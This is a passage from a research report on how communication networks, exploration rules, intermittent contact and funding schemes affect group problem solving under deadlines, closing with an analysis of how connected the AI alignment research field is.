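The figure for round 13 is from the dissertation, which covers seven pairs, and the others are from the published article. By the end, the sparse group was ahead in all eight pairs, on both its best model and its average. Its best model was on average 20% better than the dense group's. Four of the eight sparse groups found the best possible model, and none of the dense groups did. Eight pairs are not many, but if the networks made no difference, the chance of all eight favoring the same type of network would be only 2 in 256, or about 0.8% (own arithmetic).

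As in the invented example at the start, the result depends on the measure. The sparse groups were ahead on average throughout when judged by the best model anyone held. By the average model, they started well behind and overtook the dense groups partway through. By the running total, they caught up with only two rounds left.

We can also estimate the effect of a random deadline by assuming that the sparse groups' average model overtook the dense groups' somewhere between rounds 4 and 8, and that the running totals became equal at round 13. The formula used above for Lazer and Friedman's networks then gives a break-even horizon of about 8 to 11 rounds (own arithmetic), which is shorter than the competition.

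People in the dense and sparse groups tried new models equally often, but the sparse groups found 36% more distinct models. In the first round, 64% of the people in the dense groups copied the best model available, so most of them were then testing changes to the same model.

As in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, people who all work from the same model soon run out of new changes to test. If ten people each test one of the 14 possible changes at random every round, any given change has a 98% chance of being tested within five rounds (own calculation).

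Brackbill therefore argues that the dense groups would not have done better with more time. This seems right for the competition as he ran it, but it depends on the fact that the software did not let anyone keep a worse model, even temporarily. He also ran one extra pair of groups in which people could change several variables at once. The sparse group still did 11% better, which is reassuring but only weak evidence because it comes from a single pair. People changed several variables in 38% of their attempts, but these larger changes led to an improvement only 9.8% of the time, compared with 19.4% for single changes.

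The competition's result agrees with an earlier one from a much simpler game. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers with hidden scores and showed them their neighbours' guesses and the scores those guesses earned. Networks with more long-range links did better when the problem needed little exploration, while networks built from local cliques did better when a broad search helped. An earlier conference version, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005), reports that on a problem with a single peak, groups were fastest when everyone could see everyone else's guesses and scores.

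Robert Goldstone explained the result for harder problems in a Newswise press release. Different cliques could work towards different answers, while a few links between them let a promising answer spread. These groups were partly connected, much like Fang's, so their success doesn't show that fewer links are always better on hard problems.

### Games that the better-connected groups won

Mason and Watts obtained the opposite result in 2012 with a larger set of experiments. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map of a desert for oil. In each of 15 rounds, the players chose a spot to drill and saw what it yielded, along with where three other players had drilled and what they had found. The map had one rich field hidden among many poorer ones, which should have favoured slow communication. Groups did better when the network linked any two players by a short path,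 so that news travelled quickly.

In these games, every player had three contacts, whatever the network. The experiment therefore compared different arrangements of the same number of links, not sparse networks with dense ones. It counts against the idea that spreading news slowly helps in a hard search, but it doesn't show how players with fewer contacts would have done.

In a different kind of task, having too few contacts did do harm. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave groups of 16 people 25 minutes to predict the attacker, target, location and time of a fictional terrorist attack. There were between 69 and 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading. Each person could search for clues once a minute, pass them to her contacts, enter her own theories and look at her contacts' theories. She earned 15 cents a minute for each of the four questions she currently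 had right.

The researchers compared four networks over 51 runs. The first consisted of four close-knit groups of four with a few links between them. The second had similar groups arranged in a hierarchy. For the third, they turned some of the links within groups into shortcuts across the network. The fourth was a cycle. The table gives estimates for the first set of clues and for people new to the task, calculated for this report by adding the researchers' estimated difference for each network to their baseline.

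| Network | Contacts per person | Clues found by searching | Times each clue was found | Different theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked groups | 3.5 | 267 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 269 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Groups with shortcuts | 3.6 | 274 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Cycle | 2 | 313 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

People in the cycle searched the most but earned the least. The cycle and the linked groups both found about 66 different clues (own arithmetic, dividing the third column by the fourth), but the cycle needed 17% more successful searches because its members couldn't see when somebody else already had a clue. Their independence produced about six more theories per run than in the linked groups, but in this task the extra theories were worth less than the lost coordination.

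The cycle had both fewer links and less clustering than the linked groups. The network with shortcuts is a better test of clustering, because its members had about as many contacts as those in the linked groups. It also produced more theories than the linked groups and earned 9% less. The difference between the hierarchy and the linked groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Clustering did harm even here, because people whose contacts were linked to each other copied more theories, and those theories were more often wrong. This is the danger that Zollman's model describes, but it did not decide the outcome. Networks with fewer clusters might have done better on a problem with fewer facts to collect and more ways to misread them.

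It is unclear from Shore and colleagues' results whether the cycle was gaining ground towards the end. People were paid for each minute they held a right answer, so finding it after five minutes earned five times as much as finding it after 21 (own arithmetic). A group that started slowly but was ahead by minute 25 could still have earned less over the whole run. This measure is most like the running total in the data science competition, on which the sparse groups only just caught up.

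A more recent experiment, *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), also found a disadvantage for weakly connected groups. Participants all wanted their group to settle on the correct action, but they received noisy information and could share it only locally. Groups agreed on the correct action less often when they were larger, had fewer local links and had an uneven spread of information. Small pockets of people held on to a wrong belief. A pocket of dissent could be useful in the data science competition, where one of its members might find a better model, but it prevents success when everyone has to agree.

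### Copying all of an answer or part of it

The conflicting results of the data science competition and the oil game are harder to explain by differences in the task. In both, people had 15 rounds to search for a good solution among many. Brackbill thinks the main difference is what people could copy.

In the competition, a participant could either copy a model exactly or change one variable in their own, but not both in the same round. In the oil game, a player who saw a neighbour strike oil could drill nearby, which is partly copying and partly exploring, and can turn up something better than the neighbour's find. Players in the oil game explored more in fast networks than in slow ones, whereas in the competition the network made no difference to how much people explored. If following the leader still produces new information, a fast network loses less when everyone follows.

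Shore and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They point out that Lazer and Friedman's simulations and the oil game gave conflicting results on whether efficient networks explore more, but that clustering went with less exploration in both. A player in a cluster may see several neighbours on the same spot and take this as evidence that they are right. A slow network made of clusters could then have both problems, because news of a good spot spreads slowly between clusters while people within each one still copy each other.

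The two explanations could both be true, and the experiments were not designed to separate them. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, in which conformity reversed the ranking of the networks, fit the second one better. So does what people seem to do when they have a choice. *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group* (Wisdom, Song and Goldstone, 2013) found that people searching a complex space combined three cues: how well a solution scored, how popular its parts were and how similar it was to their own. No single copying rule from the simulations describes this behaviour.

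Brackbill and Centola argue that earlier experiments had not clearly separated a solution's popularity from its quality. To test Lazer and Friedman's theory as it stood, they showed people the scores and a leader board and rewarded constant improvement, which made quality the dominant cue. Their result therefore strongly confirms the theory under its own assumptions, but it applies best to fields where everybody can see who is ahead and feels pressure to catch up.

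In the simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can copy a better colleague, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, or work with a colleague who has different skills and reach solutions that neither would find alone. Slow networks do better when copying dominates, and fast ones do better when collaboration dominates. The model also implies that groups whose members only copy often do worse than the same people working independently. In the oil game, connected groups generally did better than people working alone, which is a further sign that the players were doing more than copying. An experiment that varied how much people could collaborate would be a better test than this simulation.

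Individual and group interests may also conflict. Mason (2011) describes an online group task in which individuals did better by exploiting solutions that others had already found, while the group did better if people explored. This resembles the free-riding in the models of strategic experimentation. The conflict does not seem to have determined the outcome of the data science competition, where people in both networks explored equally often. Participants there had little to gain by waiting, since a failed attempt lost them only the round.

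### Joining separate lines of work

Sometimes the best solution combines two lines of work that nobody would pursue together from the start. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) tested this by comparing fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a computer task in which people built solutions step by step.

People tended to learn from whoever was most successful, so everyone in a fully connected group quickly took up the line of work that had got ahead first. The partly connected groups kept more than one line going. When members later combined these lines, they produced complex solutions that no fully connected group reached.

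In Derex and Boyd's task, a sparse network has an advantage that the data science competition doesn't capture. In the competition, a sparse group won if one person found a better solution than the others. In the task, the losing line of work was also valuable, because the best solutions needed parts from both lines. A community that drops one line also loses the combination, even if that line did look worse at the time.

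A deadline matters more when a problem requires combining separate lines of work, because two steps have to happen in order. The lines must first get far enough to be worth combining, and then someone who knows about both must combine them. A group that runs out of time between these steps has two unfinished lines, each of which probably had fewer people working on it than the single line in a dense group. The parts of the group must also be linked by the second step, since completely separate parts would keep their diversity but never combine their work.

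### How much time is enough

A sparse group needs time for someone to find a better solution and for the others to hear about it. In the data science competition, spreading the news took little time. It could reach everyone in a ring of ten in three rounds and in a ring of twenty in five, and the groups had 15. In a ring of 1,000 people, each linked to the two nearest on either side, it would take 250 rounds (own arithmetic). The early crossing in the experiment may therefore be due as much to the small size of the groups as to the benefits of a sparse network. A larger community would need some links between distant members to get a similar result, but too many would make it behave like the dense groups.

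A network with few links can still be fast. If 16 people are connected by linking 15 of them only to the one at the hub, the network has 15 links and nobody is more than two steps from anybody else. Arranging the same people in a cycle takes 16 links, and the greatest distance is eight steps (own arithmetic).

Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, tested networks of this general type with 1,620 people. Groups had 15 minutes to solve a murder mystery in which the early clues pointed to the wrong suspect and the decisive ones came only later. The measure of success was how many people had the right answer at the end. Centralised networks were better at abandoning the wrong suspect. People at the edge had little contact with one another, so they were less likely to get stuck on the majority's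 answer. People at the centre could pick up a good new idea and pass it on.

This benefit disappeared when the people at the centre influenced the others but did not learn from them. Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, which everybody watches, shows a similar risk. The mystery also had clues that could show a consensus to be wrong. With weak evidence like that of Zollman's researchers, the people at the centre might not recognise a good idea from the edge, and could discourage everyone else at the same time.

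Practice can affect performance more than the network does. In Shore and colleagues' terrorism task, groups on their third run earned $1.83 more per minute than groups on their first, while the gap between the best and worst networks was 66 cents. That improvement came within a single laboratory session. People who spend years on a problem presumably learn a great deal about how to search, whom to trust and when to stop copying, and it isn't obvious that the networks would rank in the same order for them.

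### From minutes to years

These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect. In a real field, the connected researchers may also be better funded or working on easier problems. Random assignment removes such differences, so we can be fairly confident that the network was the reason the sparse group won in all eight pairs. The competition also confirmed the mechanism, since people explored equally often in both networks but tried a wider range of options in the sparse one.

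The most obvious gap is the length of play. Mason, Suri and Watts (2016), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, point out that experiments on repeated games typically last a few hours at most, while people outside the laboratory may have years of experience. They analysed 571 experiments spread over two years and found that, in a public goods game, players became less generous on average with experience. The study was about cooperation, not search, but exploration is also a public good, so newcomers may share and explore more willingly than the same people would after a few years in a competitive field.

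When participants in Shore and colleagues' experiment shared a clue, they did so quickly and used all their available links 93% of the time on average. The researchers note that slower sharing over a longer period might lead to different results. Scientists often publish a result a year or more after obtaining it and read only some of what their colleagues write, so a field that appears densely connected may already behave like a sparse network.

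People in real fields can also choose whom to talk to. A researcher who hears that another group is ahead can email that group, whereas Brackbill's participants had no way to add a link. Brackbill warns that one new link across a sparse network can speed up communication dramatically and undo the separation.

In the data science competition, the dense groups led on average after the first few rounds, but this is limited evidence that they would have won a shorter contest, because every group knew that it had 15 rounds. People with only five might have copied sooner or taken bigger risks, which could have changed the result for either network. To find the effect of a deadline, experimenters would have to give some groups less time than others, and preferably end some games without warning.

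Feedback is the hardest part of these experiments to carry over to real research. A participant in the competition learned a new model's exact score within a minute. The experimenters could also find the best model by checking all 16,384 by computer, while a group of ten could test at most 150, or under 1% (own arithmetic). Research results are slower and noisier, and none of these search games tests how much longer that would make the wait.

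If a round of research takes six months, the 8 to 11 rounds needed to break even in the data science competition would take four to five and a half years (own calculation). That is optimistic for a sparse field, because it assumes about ten people, clear results and a problem on which the early leader is stuck.

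## Ways to keep approaches alive without cutting links

Having fewer links between researchers protects a good idea by slowing the spread of all news, so even the runs that would have gone well anyway take longer. Stubbornness, deliberate exploration and temporary separation can also keep researchers testing different approaches for a while, and some of these add much less delay.

### Stubborn researchers

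*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) begins with the history of peptic ulcers. By the early twentieth century, doctors had two explanations, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings were due to contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in a human stomach in 1979, and his colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

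Zollman thinks the field might have lost less time if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of its readers had been too stubborn to believe it. But stubbornness has limits. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but hardly anyone saw his evidence because he couldn't get it published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Palmer's mistake also differs from the bad luck in the models, because anyone who repeated his study with the same stain would probably have made the same mistake.

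To study stubbornness, Zollman changed how his modelled researchers form beliefs. Each now has a separate estimate for each of two methods, in the form of a beta distribution. This works as if she had already seen α successes and β failures, so her estimate of the success rate is α/(α+β). After $n$ real trials with $s$ successes, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The larger α and β are, the more stubborn she is. With α = 1 and β = 3, her estimate is 0.25, and a batch of 1,000 trials with 503 successes moves it to 0.502. With α = 1,000 and β = 3,000, the same batch moves it only to 0.30 (own arithmetic).

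The better method succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%. Zollman stopped each run after 10,000 rounds and counted it as a success only if every researcher favoured the better method. When he drew α and β from between 0 and 4, the cycle again did better than the wheel, and the wheel did better than the complete network. He then raised the upper limit in communities of seven researchers. Limits up to 1,000 made little difference, and at about 3,000 the three networks did almost equally well. At higher limits the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best.

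The complete network improved because its members no longer gave up a good method too early. The sparse networks got worse because many of them had still not agreed when the run stopped after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts these as failures because that is already an extremely long time.

An example shows why the combination is so slow. Suppose a researcher starts with α = 2,000 and β = 5,000 for the better method, an estimate of 0.29, and correctly rates the worse one at 0.499. She needs to see about 1.49 million trials of the better method before she prefers it. If one colleague supplies 1,000 a round, that takes 1,493 rounds. In a complete network of seven, one such colleague persuades everyone else in that time. In a cycle of seven, three people on each side have to be persuaded in turn, which takes about 4,500 rounds. If the starting estimate is 0.07, the cycle takes about 9,000 rounds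 (own arithmetic).

Zollman writes in his abstract that communities with both features stay diverse indefinitely. His simulations show only that they stay diverse for 10,000 rounds, and the example suggests that many would eventually agree. The difference hardly matters to anyone with a deadline.

Stubborn researchers are slow even in a complete network. They needed 1,493 rounds in the example, while a complete network of 100 open-minded researchers needed only 20 on a similar problem. The time grows in proportion to α + β, so researchers with a tenth of the time should be about a tenth as stubborn. Stubbornness needs no central direction, but it is hard to reduce when time gets short. It can also harm the stubborn researchers and the people who depend on their work, because the method they continue with may be worse.

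### A stricter rule for giving up

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring more data before scientists drop a method. In Zollman's earlier model, this can be a rule that a scientist takes up the new method if their belief in it is above 0.5, but drops it only if that belief falls below 0.1.

The rule has a large effect on reliability. To push a researcher's confidence in the method from one half down to 0.1, the evidence against it has to be nine times as strong, and when the method is actually better, this is about a ninth as likely to happen. In a complete network of six with a failure rate of 20%, failures would fall to about 4%. About 1.6 percentage points of that come from cases in which nobody starts out above one half, which the rule can't prevent (own arithmetic).

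The rule delays the community mainly when the new method is worse, and barely slows adoption when it is better. If the two possible success rates are 50.1% and 49.9%, researchers would run about 275 extra batches of 1,000 trials on a worse method before abandoning it. That takes about 90 rounds if three people are still using the method and 275 if only one is (own arithmetic).

Researchers would have to agree on the threshold, or a journal or regulator could set it, but nobody needs to tell individuals what to work on. The burden falls on researchers who persist with a method that looks bad, and in medicine on their patients.

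### Occasional exploration

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, modeled researchers who each have a small probability, epsilon, of trying the method they think is worse. The community therefore keeps getting results about a method it has rejected, and can return to it if rejecting it was a mistake.

How long recovery takes depends on epsilon and the number of researchers. Suppose a complete network has wrongly gone back to the known method, and its most hopeful member's belief in the new one has dropped to 0.4. If the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time and each trial batch is 1,000 uses, she needs evidence from about 51 batches to return to 0.5. The table shows how many rounds this takes if evidence arrives at its average rate (own arithmetic).

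| Epsilon | Six researchers | A hundred researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,450 | 507 |
| 1% | 845 | 51 |
| 10% | 84 | 5 |

Once the most hopeful researcher returns to the new method, her results help persuade the next most hopeful, and so on. With 100 researchers and an epsilon of 1%, the whole community would have returned to it after roughly 140 rounds (own arithmetic), though bad luck could make this take considerably longer.

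Occasional exploration is much better than removing links. Among 100 researchers, removing links prevented failures in fewer than 1% of runs and made success take about 100 times as long. If everyone in the complete network had instead explored 1% of the time, the successful runs would have taken about as long as before, and most of the failed runs would probably have recovered within a few hundred rounds.

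In a small community, which network is better can depend on epsilon, the rate of exploration. Suppose six researchers have a deadline of 1,500 rounds, and their reliability is 0.80 in the complete network and 0.90 in a sparse network that converges by round 1,400. At an epsilon of 0.1%, the complete network has no time to correct most of its mistakes, so the sparse one is more likely to be right at the deadline. At 10%, the complete network recovers after about 270 rounds on average and is the better choice (own arithmetic). More exploration thus favours more links, because early mistakes in a dense community are corrected sooner and do less harm. Rosenstock and colleagues report that differences between networks also disappear at some settings of Kummerfeld and Zollman's model.

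Exploration takes up a share epsilon of the community's work for as long as it continues, and that share should shrink as a deadline approaches. If changing anyone's mind takes 51 batches and the community produces one exploratory batch per round, exploration that starts 30 rounds before the deadline will rarely change the final answer.

What works for a researcher on her own is a poor basis for choosing epsilon. In *Wisdom of the Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) found that for many common methods of choosing between options, how well a method performs in isolation in the long run is essentially unrelated to how well it performs in a network. They studied only long-run performance, so their result gives no guidance on speed.

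The harder problem is getting people to explore at all when they could leave exploring to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would help in some situations.

### Assigning somebody to the unpopular method

The community could get the same evidence from a few full-time explorers as from everyone exploring occasionally. In a community of 100, one researcher who always works on the neglected method produces as many results as 100 who each spend 1% of their time on it. In a community of six, one full-time explorer uses a sixth of the total effort but brings the most hopeful colleague's credence in the method back to one half in 51 rounds (own arithmetic).

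Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, prefer the second arrangement where research needs expensive equipment or long training, because laboratories in these fields can't easily switch topics at short notice. They suggest that funding bodies give most of their money to the most promising approaches and keep a smaller amount for the others, with long-term grants to protect the laboratories that continue with them. Funders could support more exploration when accuracy matters most and less when the field needs a decent answer quickly.

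This remedy needs more central direction than the others discussed so far. Someone must know which approaches a field is neglecting and be able to fund them. That is easier in a field with one or two main funders than in one with many. According to figures Wu and O'Connor cite, businesses perform 75% of research and development in the United States and fund 72% of it, so public funders control only a small part of the total.

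The people assigned to the unpopular method take most of the risk. They are less likely to discover anything and so less likely to get credit, so Wu and O'Connor think fairness may require compensating them. Medical ethics also limits what people may be asked to test, because a doctor may enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A funder can respect this limit by paying doctors who disagree to test the treatments they each prefer, but a treatment that almost nobody believes in may have to go untested.

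Wu and O'Connor suggest a lottery for cases where experts also disagree about which approaches are promising. Reviewers would first reject the clearly inadequate proposals and perhaps accept a few exceptional ones. The rest would go into a draw, possibly with better odds for the approaches the reviewers prefer. A funder has to run the lottery but doesn't have to know which outsider will turn out to be right. However, if each of ten grants has a 10% chance of going to a neglected approach, there is a 35% chance that none does (own arithmetic). A community that can run only one round of grants before its deadline would be safer reserving a grant for a neglected approach.

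Assigned exploration would not have corrected Palmer's error if the assigned laboratory had used his stain. When laboratories might share a flawed testing method, a funder needs to pay for different tests of the same idea. This is a separate kind of diversity from having people work on different ideas.

### Distrust, secrecy and late agreement

Some behaviours that are already common in science also keep researchers apart, though few people would recommend them. Wu and O'Connor review models in which researchers favour evidence that fits their beliefs, distrust members of another group, ignore the work of lower-status colleagues, or keep their results secret. In moderation, each of these behaviours can make at least part of a community more likely to find the better method.

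*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the known ways to improve a group's solutions work the same way, by increasing the variety of solutions while the group is still trying to agree. Individual habit, errors in passing on information, and a sparse network can all do this. The variety may come from a wider search or from slower spread of solutions.

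Wu and O'Connor observe that, across the models they review, whatever improves the final consensus generally also delays it. For a community with a deadline, the size of the delay matters, and the delays from searching more widely and from spreading solutions more slowly can differ by a factor of ten or more, as the calculation for 100 researchers shows. Slower spreading delays every discovery, while a little extra exploration mostly delays communities that were heading for a mistake.

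The mechanisms also differ in who benefits. When a small group of companies reads everyone's research but withholds its own, the companies are more likely to reach the right answer, because everybody else has less information and spends longer testing bad options. When a dominant group ignores a marginalised one, the marginalised group learns more accurately because only it sees both groups' results. But its members may get little credit for being right, and the dominant group may never find out. In both cases, those denied information or a hearing are disadvantaged without having agreed to it.

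Wu and O'Connor therefore recommend reducing these injustices and sharing the knowledge they have produced with everyone. Companies might have to publish their results after a set period, and institutions could promote work by overlooked researchers. They also favour greater demographic diversity, since people with different backgrounds may think of different hypotheses. They warn against using the models to justify preserving distrust, and they don't recommend trying to make scientists more biased or stubborn. They think deliberately restricting communication would usually do more harm than good.

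A late consensus can do harm even if it is correct, because in the meantime doctors keep giving patients the worse treatment and money goes to approaches that have already failed. If researchers are separated too much, their disagreement can become permanent. In the models, strong distrust or strong bias towards one's own views splits the community into camps that no longer learn from each other. Companies that benefit from doubt can also prolong a debate by funding scientists whose methods tend to give answers that suit the companies.

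Distrust and secrecy can arise without anyone directing them, so nobody can make them stop on a chosen date. A community that relied on them to keep its approaches diverse might still be divided at its deadline.

### Contact at intervals

Occasional exploration works well when there are only a few methods to test, but the search for a design can require more persistence. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that is worse than the standard treatment on its own but turns out to be extremely effective in combination with something else. Occasionally retesting the drug on its own would only confirm that it is worse. Somebody has to keep working on it despite knowing this, and temporary separation is one way to allow that.

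Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested intermittent contact in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018). They asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities, a standard hard problem in computing. They randomly assigned the members of each group to see one another's routes all the time, at intervals, or never. Groups with no contact often found the best route, but their average route was poor. Groups in constant contact had a better average but found the best route less often. Groups with contact at intervals found the best route about as often as those with no contact, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact. Their routes improved most in the rounds when they made contact after a break.

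The earlier invented example with three researchers shows how this works. X starts with design 000, a local peak. Y starts with 100 and Z with 110, which score lower but can still lead to the best design, 111. Suppose the three work separately for some rounds instead of being linked in a line. In each round, each researcher tries one random change and keeps it if it helps. After these rounds, they see one another's designs and copy the best. The table gives the average score at the end of each round (own arithmetic).

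| Round | Line | Still separate | Merger in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.559 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.674 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.869 |

Merging the groups in round 2 matches the line's best result, and merging later does better. In the line, Z gives up her promising design after one round, when she hears about X's, whereas full separation lets her continue until she finds 111. When the groups merge, everyone learns of the discovery immediately. Until then, the average is lower because Y and Z aren't using X's design.

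One merger is enough in this example because everyone ends up with a solution that no single change can improve. On larger problems, where people can still find improvements after copying a colleague, it may help to separate again, as the groups in Bernstein and colleagues' study did.

### When to merge

In a planned merger, groups work separately for a fixed number of rounds and then share everything. The semi-isolated groups in Fang and colleagues' simulations instead keep the same few links throughout.

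The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, came close to this. According to Wu and O'Connor, four teams worked in isolation with different methods, which they tried on test data first. Each team produced an image from the real data before they all met to compare results. The images were similar, which increased confidence in all of them because the teams could not have copied one another's mistakes. Wu and O'Connor note that the project preserved diverse methods for studying one object, whereas the bandit models are about diverse theories. Still, the project shows that researchers will accept isolation when they know it will end.

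The best date for a merger depends on the deadline. If the last round is known and only the average score at that point matters, the three researchers in the example should merge in the last round. In practice they would also need time to check one another's results. If checking took three rounds, they would have to merge three rounds earlier.

With a random deadline, they risk running out of time while Y and Z still have poor designs. Staying separate for another round is worthwhile only if the likely improvement in the final design outweighs this risk. The next table gives the best round to merge when the deadline is random, assuming sharing takes one round (own calculation).

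| Expected number of rounds | Merge in round |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 50 | 8 |

When the expected time rises tenfold, from 5 rounds to 50, the best merger date only doubles. Each extra round of separation helps less than the one before, because somebody has probably already found 111 and the others are waiting to hear about it. So in this example, a long horizon is a weak reason for long separation. A harder problem, on which discoveries take longer, would justify later mergers.

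The merge date should also change if the expected number of rounds does. Suppose the researchers expected 50 rounds and planned to merge in round 8, but after three rounds apart they learn that they can expect only five more. They should then merge immediately. If they learn this after one round, they should stay separate for two more and then merge (own arithmetic). A sparse network can make a similar adjustment only if its members can add links quickly, and even then they have to absorb what they missed.

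A merger needs central direction only to set the date and to make sure that the groups share their work on that date. Both are difficult if the groups compete, because a group that is ahead may prefer to keep its lead, while one that is behind may ask for more time. Groups also have to share their failures and unfinished designs, since a design that looks worse may be the one that another group can complete.

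Delaying the release of the leading group's results mainly harms people who could have used them earlier. If the results concern an urgent danger, it may be wrong to withhold them even for a few rounds. The groups could agree in advance to share such findings at once and withhold only their half-finished ideas.

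## How connected alignment research is, and whether it should be more so

Separate groups help a field only if they can eventually see and judge one another's work. Alignment researchers have many ways to share results, but hardly anyone has measured who sees whose work, and researchers disagree about whether the field needs more contact or less.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats AI alignment as a technical problem within AI safety, which also covers company procedures and government standards. Its definition requires an aligned system to behave acceptably even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Fewer people work on alignment itself. In *PSA*, a forum post, two AI safety workers write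 that not much of the field's work is aimed directly at aligning superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people).

### How results travel

Much of this work bypasses journals. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers post preprints, and some publish first or mainly on LessWrong, a public discussion forum. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot whose members must first earn the trust of existing members. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for this field.

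Researchers share other results privately or not at all. AI companies do a growing share of the research, and a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release. Training programmes such as MATS connect newcomers with mentors, who presumably pass on some unpublished findings. Many researchers and funders also live and work in a few buildings, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

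In a field of 600 people, someone who closely follows the work of 30 colleagues is linked to 5% of the others (own arithmetic), so in that sense the network must be sparse. But if everyone reads the same few prominent people, one unlucky result from them can discourage the whole field, as with the "Royal Family" in Bala and Goyal's model.

Fang and colleagues' simulated organisation did best when about a tenth of its links ran between groups. If the 600 researchers worked in 60 close-knit groups of ten, that would be only 270 links between groups, or about one outside contact per person (own arithmetic). Transformer reports that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has several close friends, partners or colleagues in their own office or at a leading AI company. That part of the field may already have more contact between groups than the best arrangement in the simulation, although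 friends don't necessarily discuss their results.

### What the measurements cover

The largest study of collaboration, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), is about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with matters such as fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either field. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

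They found that 83.1% of these links joined two people on the same side. By my calculation, the figure would be about 51% if authors chose their partners without regard to field, so the divide is real.

The gap between the two fields may be narrower than it looks. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own field. Those two figures give an overall within-field share of exactly 83.1% if every link counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics (own arithmetic). Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either assigned each mixed author to one side or left them out. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

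Roytburg and Miller also find that few people bridge the gap between safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between researchers in the two fields. But this figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field. Similarly, the fields are only somewhat farther apart than they would be by chance. Five steps are enough to connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5%.

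None of this describes how alignment researchers are connected to each other. The study classes two alignment groups as safety even if they ignore each other, and it does the same with a good deal of research on robustness and security. It leaves out preprints and company reports, where many alignment results appear. Researchers can also follow somebody's results without writing a paper with them.

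*What holds AI safety together?* comes closer by mapping co-authorship within AI safety across 200 papers. One commenter estimated that including papers listed on a few more organisations' websites would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Missing papers make a field look more fragmented than it is. If the 200 were a random sample of 450, a connection between researchers that depends on two particular papers would have only about a 20% chance of appearing (own arithmetic). Another commenter asked for a citation network, which would show more directly who uses whose results.

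The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises about 800 links to work in the field. Its reviewers went through alignment preprints, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. The review gives a good idea of how many approaches exist, but it doesn't show who follows whose work.

A small study by Navaie bears on whether researchers check one another's findings. Of the ten alignment papers Navaie coded, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 27.8%. The test is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result, and later replications don't count. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

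### Building on one another's work

A common complaint on the forums is that alignment researchers don't build on each other's work. The argument is that quadrupling the number of skilled researchers doesn't cut the time needed to a quarter, because each talented newcomer starts a new line of research. In the simplest version, every line would succeed after 30 years of study, so starting more of them doesn't make the first success come sooner.

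Critics reply that completion times vary. If each line of research takes 30 years on average but might finish at any time, ten lines produce their first success after three years on average. An intermediate view is that each line needs some minimum time. With a minimum of ten years and an average of 30, the first of ten lines would finish after about 12 years (own arithmetic). Other critics think that most lines lead nowhere, but that nobody can tell which ones until someone tries them. Some point out that several groups already work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside an AI model, and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

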